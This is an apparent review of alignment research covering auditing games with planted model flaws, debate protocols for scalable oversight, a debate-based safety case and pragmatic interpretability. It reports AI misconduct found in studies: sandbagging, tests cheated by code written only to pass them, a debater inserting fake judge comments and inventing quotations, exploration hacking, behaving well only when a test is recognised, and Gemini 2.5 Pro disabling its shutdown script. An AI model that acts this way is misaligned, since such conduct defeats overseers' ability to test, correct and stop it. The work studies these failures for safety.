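| Choosing the opening words, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped on the easier targets. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse. No tool added more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

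SAEs helped the agent little overall. They helped most with a model that argued against AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 audits by conversation alone and in eight with an SAE, which showed features about AI governance and criticism of government. With two of the assisted black-box tools, it did so in 15. In both Anthropic's game and this one, a simpler method could match or beat an SAE at pointing auditors to the flaw. Cedar had evaded the black-box methods, but no game has yet shown that white-box tools reliably work where those fail.

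Sheshadri and colleagues trace part of the trouble to a gap between what a tool reveals and what the agent does with it. The agent never used plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. In another case, the target cheated on programming tasks by writing code designed only to pass the tests. The SAE showed features related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent might do better.

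The score also doesn't count false alarms. Every model in the benchmark has a planted flaw, and nine wrong guesses don't lower the agent's score if the tenth is right. An agent could score well and still flag models that have no planted flaw as readily as the UK blue team did.

A benchmark like this gives auditing researchers a score to improve, much as ARC's contest does for researchers working on mechanistic estimates. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers Go Up Science* had argued for such a measure. When a critic objected, its author replied that the objections were no reason to treat concrete problems with measurable outcomes differently from other concrete problems.

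### Does a blue-team win show that a method is safe?

If a method catches a fraction $r$ of a certain kind of flaw, the chance that it catches $n$ independent examples in a row is $r^n$. A method that caught only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time, so the January 2026 result can't rule out a catch rate that low with 95% confidence. To show a catch rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, a blue team would have to find 299 flaws in a row.

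The calculation also assumes that planted flaws are a random sample of the flaws that might arise naturally, which no red team claims. Anthropic's four teams all investigated the same model, so their three wins are evidence about only one flaw. AuditBench's thousands of audits cover only 14 behaviours. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including those in the trial game, and one blue team are too few for a statistical guarantee. They consider games useful for exposing how methods fail.

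A red team's limited effort matters more when it loses, because a larger team or a more capable AI might still succeed. If three or four people can hide a flaw from a competent blue team, then hiding one is possible. The rules can also restrict a red team. The UK red team was not allowed to train its models against white-box detectors, although earlier research had shown that such training can work. A breaker has no such limit and could describe a model that had learned to evade the detector.

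It is harder to say whether planting the flaw helps the red team or the blue team. In an informal commentary on the UK game, Taylor and Bloom argue both ways. The red team trained its models to sandbag without reasoning about it. A real sandbagger would probably have to reason about when to underperform, and overseers might be able to read that reasoning. But it might also resist attempts to draw out its abilities, which the planted models did not do. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a network, so their models may be easier to audit than one whose bad behaviour developed gradually.

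Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. In June 2026, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* called for more natural test models. Wang, Bau and Wallace measured the effect on audits in *How to train your model organism* (2026). One set of published models hid a simple rule, such as when to recommend buying a car. These models scored about 86% as high as the original model in conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again with a gentler method, which largely repaired the damage.

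They then tried to recover the rules with nine interpretability tools, including the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words as if they were its final output. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a second set of 19 models, its success had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test. This evidence is only correlational, but it suggests that a tool can look poor because the test model is broken. Some planting methods instead leave traces that make a tool look better than it is.

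As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose blending the flawed model's weights with the original's:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{flawed}}$$

The flaw and the damage are both at full strength at $q=1$ and both absent at $q=0$. The hope is that an intermediate value keeps the flaw but removes most of the damage. By the researchers' count, none of eleven earlier projects, including Anthropic's 2025 game and AuditBench, had fully reported how well its models could still hold a conversation. The current version of AuditBench does include a check of whether its models still follow instructions.

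Nobody knows which kind of planted flaw most resembles those of future models, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on many kinds. This guards against relying on a tool that works on only one kind of training, but not against a deceptively aligned model that recognises the audit. Treutlein and colleagues list such a model among the cases they did not test, and a breaker would probably raise that case first.

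## Debate protocols in proof and in experiment

Debate is a method of scalable oversight in which a second AI model looks for flaws, a job the blue team has to do itself in an auditing game. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge, such as a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. Developers train the models to win. If the truth is easier to defend than a lie when an equally capable opponent is looking for mistakes, this training should make the models honest, even on questions the judge could not have answered alone.

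### Following one line of an argument

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They based it on an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. An unaided judge can settle questions in the class NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof short enough to check. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which includes NP as well as questions that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an astronomical number of steps.

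Suppose two debaters disagree about whether the first player in a board game can force a win. The judge can't check every line of play, but the debaters can play the game out, and if neither makes a mistake, the one who was right will win.

Two debaters, Alice and Bob, can settle a disagreement about a long calculation by repeatedly halving it. Alice states what the calculation looks like halfway through, and Bob says whether the mistake is in the first half or the second. They repeat this on the half Bob picks until one step is left, which the judge checks. A calculation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds.

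Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When debaters competed to convince it, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The theoretical result, however, assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described what happened when people debated under these rules. They had already countered some dishonest tactics with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a separate copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the rest of the debate. But a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-arguments problem and had no solution to it.

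The standard example is a debate over whether a number is prime, such as 10,403, which is 101 × 103. Both debaters know from a quick calculation, such as the Fermat test, that it isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors. One debater, Alice, claims that it is prime anyway. If 10,403 is not prime, it must have a factor between 2 and 101, so she divides these 100 candidates into ten blocks of ten and claims that no block contains a factor.

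Nine of Alice's ten claims are true. Bob knows that one is false but not which, and he has to choose one to dispute. If he guesses, he has a one-in-ten chance of picking the right block and then a one-in-ten chance of picking the right number within it, so Alice wins 99 times out of 100. Bob could find the factor of a number this small by trying every candidate, but he couldn't do that for a 617-digit number like RSA-2048, so Alice would still win even though both debaters knew she was lying.

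### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, looked for rules under which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation, however much the dishonest one has. The three were at Google DeepMind at the time. Their simplest protocol avoids repeated halving:

1. Alice writes out every step of her argument in a form that a person could check.
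2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

They proved that for a procedure of $T$ steps, an honest debater needs computing time of order $T\log T$, and the judge needs a fixed number of human judgements regardless of $T$. Both debaters follow the same agreed procedure, so Bob can find the error by carrying it out himself and looking for the first step where Alice departs from it. In the example, Alice would have to write out all 100 divisions, and the false one would be easy to spot. With a 617-digit number she could never finish the list, so she could not make this argument.

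Human judges don't always agree, so another version of the protocol treats each judgement as a probability. The procedure must be $K$-Lipschitz, meaning that if every judgement's probability changes by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final answer changes by less than $K\delta$. The judge then needs about $K^2$ human judgements, and the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises this rate. The method saves effort only if $K$ is much smaller than $\sqrt T$, which means that no small set of judgements can affect the answer too much.

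Suppose Alice is reviewing the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the organisers ask human raters only whether the study has such a flaw, so nobody has to check the rest of the review. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

A computer has checked a proof of this second theorem. The proof assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and that people could in principle check the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument people can check may be far too long for an AI to write, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. A programming assistant, for instance, would have to document how and why every piece of its code works.

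### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to following a single line through the argument, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator. Irving did this work at the UK AI Security Institute.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how probable he thinks a "yes" answer is.
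2. Alice breaks her argument into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim. After the last round, a person judges a claim simple enough to check directly.

In each round, the protocol compares Bob's earlier probability for the current claim with the one his new probabilities imply. If Alice correctly predicted the direction of the difference, she gains and Bob loses the same amount, with later rounds counting for more.

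In the prime-number example, Bob can say that exactly one block contains a factor and that each block has a 10% chance of being the one. Suppose Alice picks a block and bets that 10% is too high. Nine times out of ten she is right and gains 0.1, and once in ten times she is wrong and loses 0.9:

$$0.9\times 0.1 - 0.1\times 0.9 = 0$$

She gains nothing on average, because Bob has been honest about his uncertainty and she knows no more than he does about where the flaw is.

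The general theorem depends on two assumptions about Alice's honest arguments. She must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and the arguments must be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong,

$$\Pr[\text{conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. The claim that most studies support the drug has $\rho = 4$, so a 2.5% doubt about each study leads to at most a 10% doubt about the claim. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has $\rho = 10$, so a 2.5% doubt about each subclaim could add up to a 25% doubt about the argument.

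For a debate with $d$ levels of subclaims, they proved that an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on questions where both assumptions hold. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can limit her average payoff to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice answers correctly}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where Bob can make $\eta$ as small as he likes by using more computation. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. If the assumptions nearly always hold, and Alice plays as well as she can against a Bob who responds as well as he can to her, then nearly all her answers are correct.

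The limit on a dishonest Alice doesn't depend on stability. If an honest argument is unstable, Bob can defeat it by casting a little doubt on many subclaims. The protocol then rejects a true conclusion, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Mathematical proofs usually depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking them with software and reserving debate for conclusions that rest on a body of uncertain evidence.

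The guarantee has other limits. Bob's computation contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each round. The factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so the debaters could not consider thirty drug studies in one step. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and it constructs him by gradient descent using the correct answers, which nobody has in the cases that matter. Finally, the result is an average over questions. It falls short of the worst-case standard because a deceptive model could save its errors for the few questions where they would do most harm.

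The first version of the paper contained an error in the main theorem because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead. The corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### What judges gain from a debate

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. In 2023 and 2024, several teams tested both on questions about a text that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Judges were more accurate with debate, first when people debated and then when language models did. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers found weaker and less consistent benefits on mathematics, programming and logic questions with no hidden text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests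 that some of the earlier benefit came from debaters quoting the hidden text, which did not make judges better at checking arguments.

The comparison could also overstate debate's advantage. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the consultant in these experiments had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Debate would have a smaller advantage over a consultant that was free to give its own answer.

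In 2025, Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success in every game fell as the overseen model grew stronger.

Elasky and colleagues let the proposer choose its answer and let a critic agree or disagree with it. The judge saw the whole problem and had to decide whether the answer was correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

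| Debater | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes were not statistically significant. In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish this as a rule.

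Judges did just as well when the organisers removed the rebuttals and showed them only the answer and one critique. This result fits poorly with the theory, in which debate gets its power from going deeper in each round. The problems may have been easy enough to settle with one critique. Elasky and colleagues also did not test whether rebuttals help during training.

Weak judges may also benefit from a different format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement together instead of trying to defeat each other. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while stronger judges did 2.8% and 3.7% worse.

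Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied 507 human judgements on little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. By design, about half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater spoke three times, for at most 100 words.

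| Judge and format | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3 | 79.0 |

The improvement for people is encouraging because the debaters had no hidden text to quote. But people who had read a debate were still wrong more than four times in ten, and guessing would be wrong only five times in ten. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not significant either.

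### Training models to debate

A judge who copes well with ordinary debaters may still fail against models trained to persuade that judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by training a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with reinforcement learning on hard mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which never saw the correct answers and did not change during training.

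1. Alice, played by the model in training, solves a problem.
2. Bob, played by the same model with different instructions, criticises the solution.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest.

The comparison run had no Bob. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she had learned to exploit the judge by inserting fake comments attributed to the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

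When Bob took part, the judge's verdicts remained accurate for much longer and Alice kept her gains. Her best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers trained her on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on correct answers. Keeping the gains matters more than the small, two-point improvement, because without correct answers a developer would not know when to stop training.

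Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by not letting it reason before answering and limiting it to 50 words. Debate still helped, and letting Alice reply to Bob's criticism helped further. In another test, they instructed Alice to give wrong answers. After training, Alice was about as accurate as usual despite the instruction. This is a mild test of misalignment, because a model with a goal of its own might resist training in ways that a model following a prompt does not.

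These results depended on a word limit for Bob. In early runs without one, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won nearly every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left Bob less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

Even with the limit, Bob did not become honest. He seldom conceded when Alice was right, although some versions of his instructions told him to, and he quibbled over the wording of problems. He invented quotations when the judge was weakened. Wells and colleagues, a separate team, also found in 2026 that debate training improved accuracy while critics learned to win with spurious objections. Alice's answers can improve under these conditions, but a developer cannot rely on what Bob says.

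### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute worked out what such an argument would require if an AI company used debate to train an agent that does the company's research (*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, 2025). They wanted to show that the agent would not sabotage this work, for example by faking results.

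In their scenario, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question, works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Throughout, the company keeps using debate to train the agent on its answers and actions.

The argument has four main claims: training has brought the debaters close to their best possible strategies, debaters who play that well answer most questions correctly, the error rate stays low after deployment, and the agent can't cause a disaster with the few errors it does make. For instance, if sabotage required 50 bad actions, an agent that took 1,000 actions and made errors in at most 1% of them would make no more than 10, well short of the number required.

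To support the second claim, Buhl and colleagues imagine an exhaustive debate that considers every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge assess every branch. Nobody could afford to run it. They want to prove that an actual debate gives nearly the same answers, and then argue separately that the exhaustive one would reach the truth. These are the premises, with the evidence as of late 2026:

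| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| Efficient debaters with good enough strategies exist | Proved for prover–estimator debate, if its assumptions hold |
| Training continues until the debaters stop improving | Tested in a simpler game |
| The debaters have found their best strategies and are not holding back | Assumed |
| An actual debate gives nearly the same answers as the exhaustive one | Proved on average, if the same assumptions hold |
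| Arguments about AI research are stable | Assumed |
| The exhaustive debate would reach the truth | Assumed, with some theoretical support |
| People judge the final steps without large systematic errors | Partly tested, with mixed results |
| A model can stand in for the human judges | Assumed |
| Further training keeps errors rare after deployment | Assumed, with an argument but no test |
| A small number of errors can't do great harm | Assumed from the design of the data centre |

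The two proved premises rely on stability, which is an assumption. The proof was not yet available when Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch, and the version published a month later contained the error. The sketch is not at fault, since it describes its evidence as hypothetical, but the error shows how much of a safety case a gap in one theorem can affect.

Kenton and colleagues tested whether training settles down by matching debaters from one stage of training against opponents from slightly earlier and later stages. Neither side improved consistently after about 40% of the run. But debaters can stop improving without having found their best strategies. A model might also deliberately avoid a strategy so that training can't reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use certain good counterarguments because it doesn't want people to know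 about them.

Nobody knows how to rule this out. One suggestion is to keep Alice fixed, train Bob further and see whether Alice's reward falls. Another is to use ARC's heuristic explanations to estimate whether the debaters stopped improving because they reached their best strategies or because they failed to explore. Buhl and colleagues expect a solution to need new white-box techniques, so the safety case based on debate may depend on the same unsolved problems as ARC's programme.

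Human judges are another weak point. Their random mistakes should average out over training, but debaters can learn to exploit a systematic bias. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studied this using debates that varied the style of reasoning but kept each speaker's facts and conclusions fixed.

Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques are enough to turn their sketch into a strong safety argument. The sketch also excludes settings where a few errors could be catastrophic. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment more generally, because developers tend to write them to justify a finished system. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use safety cases to look for hazards throughout a system's life.

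### Funding for theory and experiments

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) based the alignment section of its research agenda on the gaps in the sketch. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, with just over £15 million. AISI later announced 60 grants and another £12 million. According to the Alignment Project, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that OpenAI had contributed about £5.6 million, that the projects spanned eight countries, and that a second round would follow later in 2026.

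The other partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the British government's research agencies. The fund typically gives each project £50,000 to £1 million and can also provide computing resources. It seeks researchers in fields ranging from cognitive science, which could help explain how human judges make mistakes, to learning theory, which could show whether training is likely to find good strategies. Its advisers include Shafi Goldwasser, whose work on interactive proofs inspired doubly-efficient debate.

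### Ideal players and trained models

An experimenter could object that we can learn little about trained models from these theorems. The theorems describe the best possible strategies, but Bob's behaviour in the DeepMind experiment resulted from what the judge happened to reward. No theorem predicted that he would win by writing at length, and a simple word limit did more to fix this than any of the proved protocols. A small flaw in the assumptions could also make a proof irrelevant to a real system.

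Even a debater's objective can undermine a guarantee. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) considers debaters who try to minimise their losses in the worst case. If the opponent is always right, the responding debater loses every round whatever it does, so by this standard all its strategies are equally good and it has no reason to learn to spot mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the judge makes far fewer errors when debaters instead minimise regret, the gap between their results and what they could have achieved.

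Theorists can reply that results like this one help experimenters decide what to test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use their proof to recommend giving the debaters different roles, asking Bob for probabilities, and training him more often than Alice so that she always faces a strong opponent. The proof also shows why a developer should measure whether arguments are stable, which someone looking only at accuracy scores would be unlikely to consider.

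Voudouris and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds in 2026 that systematic errors by a judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might help. Carro and colleagues tested this idea. Weighted voting was the most accurate group method for human judges, but no group method significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges, even when more judges were added. This result matters to developers who plan to replace human juries with AI ones.

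Experimenters have used much less of the theory of obfuscated arguments. The DeepMind team gave its debaters different roles, but Bob stated no probabilities and Alice did not divide her solution into subclaims for further debate. Elasky and colleagues say that their protocol differs from the ones in the theorems. These experiments therefore can't show whether trained models would learn to hide a flaw where neither debater can find it, or whether prover–estimator debate would stop them.

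## Whether the two sides share more than a vocabulary

There are four degrees to which theory and experiment could have drawn closer. This scale is the reference's own, and the researchers discussed here do not use it.

| Degree | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Shared terms | Both sides use the same words |
| Shared problem statements | One side works on a problem as the other defined it, without dropping the difficult conditions |
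| A shared standard of success | Both sides would accept or reject a method for the same reasons |
| Results that change plans | A finding on one side alters what the other does next |

Researchers can reach one degree of convergence without reaching another. For example, a laboratory might abandon a method because of a theorem and still disagree with the theorist about what would count as a solution. Both sides now plainly use the same terms, but how far they have reached the other three degrees is an open question.

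### ARC's numerical benchmarks

Much of the case for real convergence rests on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) change of direction in 2025. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) explains that outperforming random sampling was a more concrete goal than ARC's earlier ones and had more direct uses. ARC had offered prizes before its 2026 contest, but it says those were either more educational or less central to its plans. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC researcher Michael Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to describe a network's structure to an estimator, and writes that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

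ARC has adopted the laboratories' habit of scoring results, but not their standard of evidence. A laboratory approves a model by generalising from a sample of its behaviour, which a mechanistic estimate is not allowed to do. Winer also rules out generalising from samples of any part of the model or of anything calculated from it.

He illustrates the difference with prime factors. Give each whole number up to $2^{30}$ a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and estimate the average score. Suppose somebody checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40:

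$$\text{sampling: } \frac{40}{1000} = 0.04 \qquad\qquad \text{mechanistic: } \frac{40}{2^{30}} \approx 0.00000004$$

Sampling relies on the unchecked numbers resembling the checked ones. The mechanistic estimator starts from zero because there is no reason to expect one score more often than the other, and it treats each number's score as unrelated to the others. The 1,000 results therefore change only 1,000 of about a billion terms. If the scores were related, the estimate could be badly wrong until someone supplied an argument explaining the relationship.

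Empirical adequacy depends on the sampler's assumption, so ARC measures its progress with numbers but rejects the reasoning a laboratory uses to approve a model. It makes an exception for facts about the world, such as how often people ask for help with their homework. Nobody can deduce that from a network, so ARC would learn it from examples. Winer justifies the exception on the grounds that training has optimised a model's weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the world that way.

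The benchmark is also easier than ARC's eventual goal, because it uses random networks, whereas a breaker would pick an unusual one. ARC hopes to turn the worst case into an average case by treating a trained network as a typical member of a smaller family of networks, but it has only tentative ideas about how to describe that family.

### Problems that laboratories borrowed

Laboratory papers do cite the theorists' problems, and the better ones, such as those on CCS and weak-to-strong training, specify which conditions they drop. This is more than borrowed vocabulary, but it falls short of a fully shared problem:

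| Concept | What both sides kept | Where they differ | Result that changed the other side's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge | No correct answers during training | Theorists require success on any model, laboratories measure it on particular ones | No clear case |
| Rare outputs | Comparison with random sampling | ARC wants to deduce a model's overall rate from its structure, laboratories mostly sample answers to known queries | No clear case |
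| Anomaly detection | Trusted examples, and normal outputs with unusual causes | ARC wants an explanation of the model, experimenters look for statistical outliers | No clear case |
| Debate | Two equal debaters and a weaker judge | Theorems assume the best possible play, experiments use trained models and simpler rules | Failures in debates between people led theorists to design new protocols |

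The closest thing to a shared standard is the comparison with sampling. ARC and the teams that estimate harmful answers both measure how much computation a method saves over running the model, though they estimate different quantities.

Research on debate provides the clearest case of experiments redirecting theory, but it fits poorly with the view that the two sides converged after 2023. Barnes and Christiano reported the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, before research had split into two approaches. Theory has also influenced research plans, though at a government body rather than an AI company. The UK's AISI used the gaps in a debate-based safety case to decide what research to fund.

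### People who changed sides

After working at OpenAI and spending his first years at ARC, Christiano headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2026 he announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was back as executive director, while still working for CAISI one day a week. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he has also joined the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI. At CAISI he takes no part in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations. He no longer has a role at METR, formerly ARC Evals, where he was an adviser and board member.

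Other researchers have made similar moves. Geoffrey Irving worked on debate at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and AISI. Vikrant Varma won an ELK prize and then helped write DeepMind's critique of unsupervised methods. According to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi went from ARC to the European AI Office.

Acknowledgements show some continuing contact. A post on the Alignment Research Center (ARC) website from early 2026, months before Christiano's return, lists him as a collaborator and thanks Irving for comments. ARC also thanked Lee Sharkey, an outside interpretability researcher, for comments on AlgZoo. But Google DeepMind's interpretability team thanked 21 people when it published its new strategy in December 2025, and none of them was Christiano or one of the six ARC researchers who had signed *Competing with sampling* two weeks earlier.

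Researchers can change employers without changing their standard of success. Christiano already wanted both theory and applied work in 2021, but he has changed his view of how to divide the effort. He now thinks that in 2016 he paid too much attention to inventing new methods and too little to scientific understanding, which he believes should make up the large majority of alignment work. But he does not expect failures of current methods to suggest replacements. He sees no conceptually surprising difference between a model that hacks a company to earn a reward and one that would try to take over a government.

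Closer cooperation is still mostly a plan. The Alignment Research Center says it is likely to combine theory with experiments and collaborate with industry laboratories "over the long term". Until then, it expects to keep working on theoretical problems unless it grows enough to branch out or becomes more pessimistic about solving them.

### The rule ARC has kept

On its front page in June 2026, ARC still gave the worst-case standard as its method. ARC says this standard is why it aims to estimate any quantity of interest, though it adds that partial success could have practical uses.

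The worst-case standard still affects ARC's plans. Because a finished network could in the worst case be too scrambled to study, ARC wants to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. An auditor who examines only a finished model assumes that training has not scrambled it. That assumption is reasonable for current networks, but the worst-case standard doesn't permit it.

The two sides also want different things from an explanation. The Alignment Research Center once described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. It now calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but says it may not be "interpretability" because people don't have to understand the explanations. Most interpretability researchers want people to understand the model, although in late 2025 they began to argue openly about how much understanding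 they needed.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. They were disappointed by the field's progress towards that goal, including their own. They now start with a "North Star", an intermediate goal towards making advanced AI go well, and choose a proxy task to measure their progress on current models. They try the simplest methods first.

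Nanda and colleagues' main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested, and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple method, despite years of work on them. The researchers also had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might itself have carried something that caused bad behaviour, though they doubt it.

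The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations. The reconstruction error fell, but nobody knew how small it had to be or how much a given reduction mattered. The team learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would perform better on unfamiliar data, which proved mostly false.

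The team could sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. While working through a list of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The team read its written reasoning and found that the model could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. Once they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

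Nanda and colleagues call complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and don't want everyone to abandon it, but they would judge it, like any other method, by its results on tasks. In the interview *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* (2025), Nanda said he saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

Leo Gao of OpenAI replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), arguing that researchers had made plenty of progress towards full understanding, including circuits that are simpler and more faithful to the network. Gao expects the main benefit to be diagnostic, since understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on.

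A commenter on the DeepMind post objected to choosing research by its expected impact, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. Nanda and colleagues had anticipated this objection and thought undirected research might produce the biggest discoveries. They disagreed among themselves about how much of it to do, but suspected that too many researchers already chose such work because they enjoyed it.

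*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that when researchers doing resource-intensive interpretability work have to beat less demanding black-box methods, the work that survives is whatever beats them, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding. The paper says researchers should commit either to understanding how the model works or to improving the score. It argues that techniques that have a model describe activations in words fail by both measures, because nobody can trace a description back to the part of the activation that produced it, and the model writing it may invent things.

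The critics' case is most persuasive for deceptive alignment. A proxy task works only if researchers can tell success from failure, and Nanda and colleagues describe how a lie detector might score perfectly by catching explicit admissions and still miss strategic deception. They recommend checking constantly whether the proxy still tracks the real goal. That is good advice, but with a deceptively aligned model, researchers may have no way to tell that the proxy has failed. The critics' own difficulty is that complete understanding remains very far away. ARC's struggle with a network of 432 parameters supports DeepMind's view of how hard it is to achieve.

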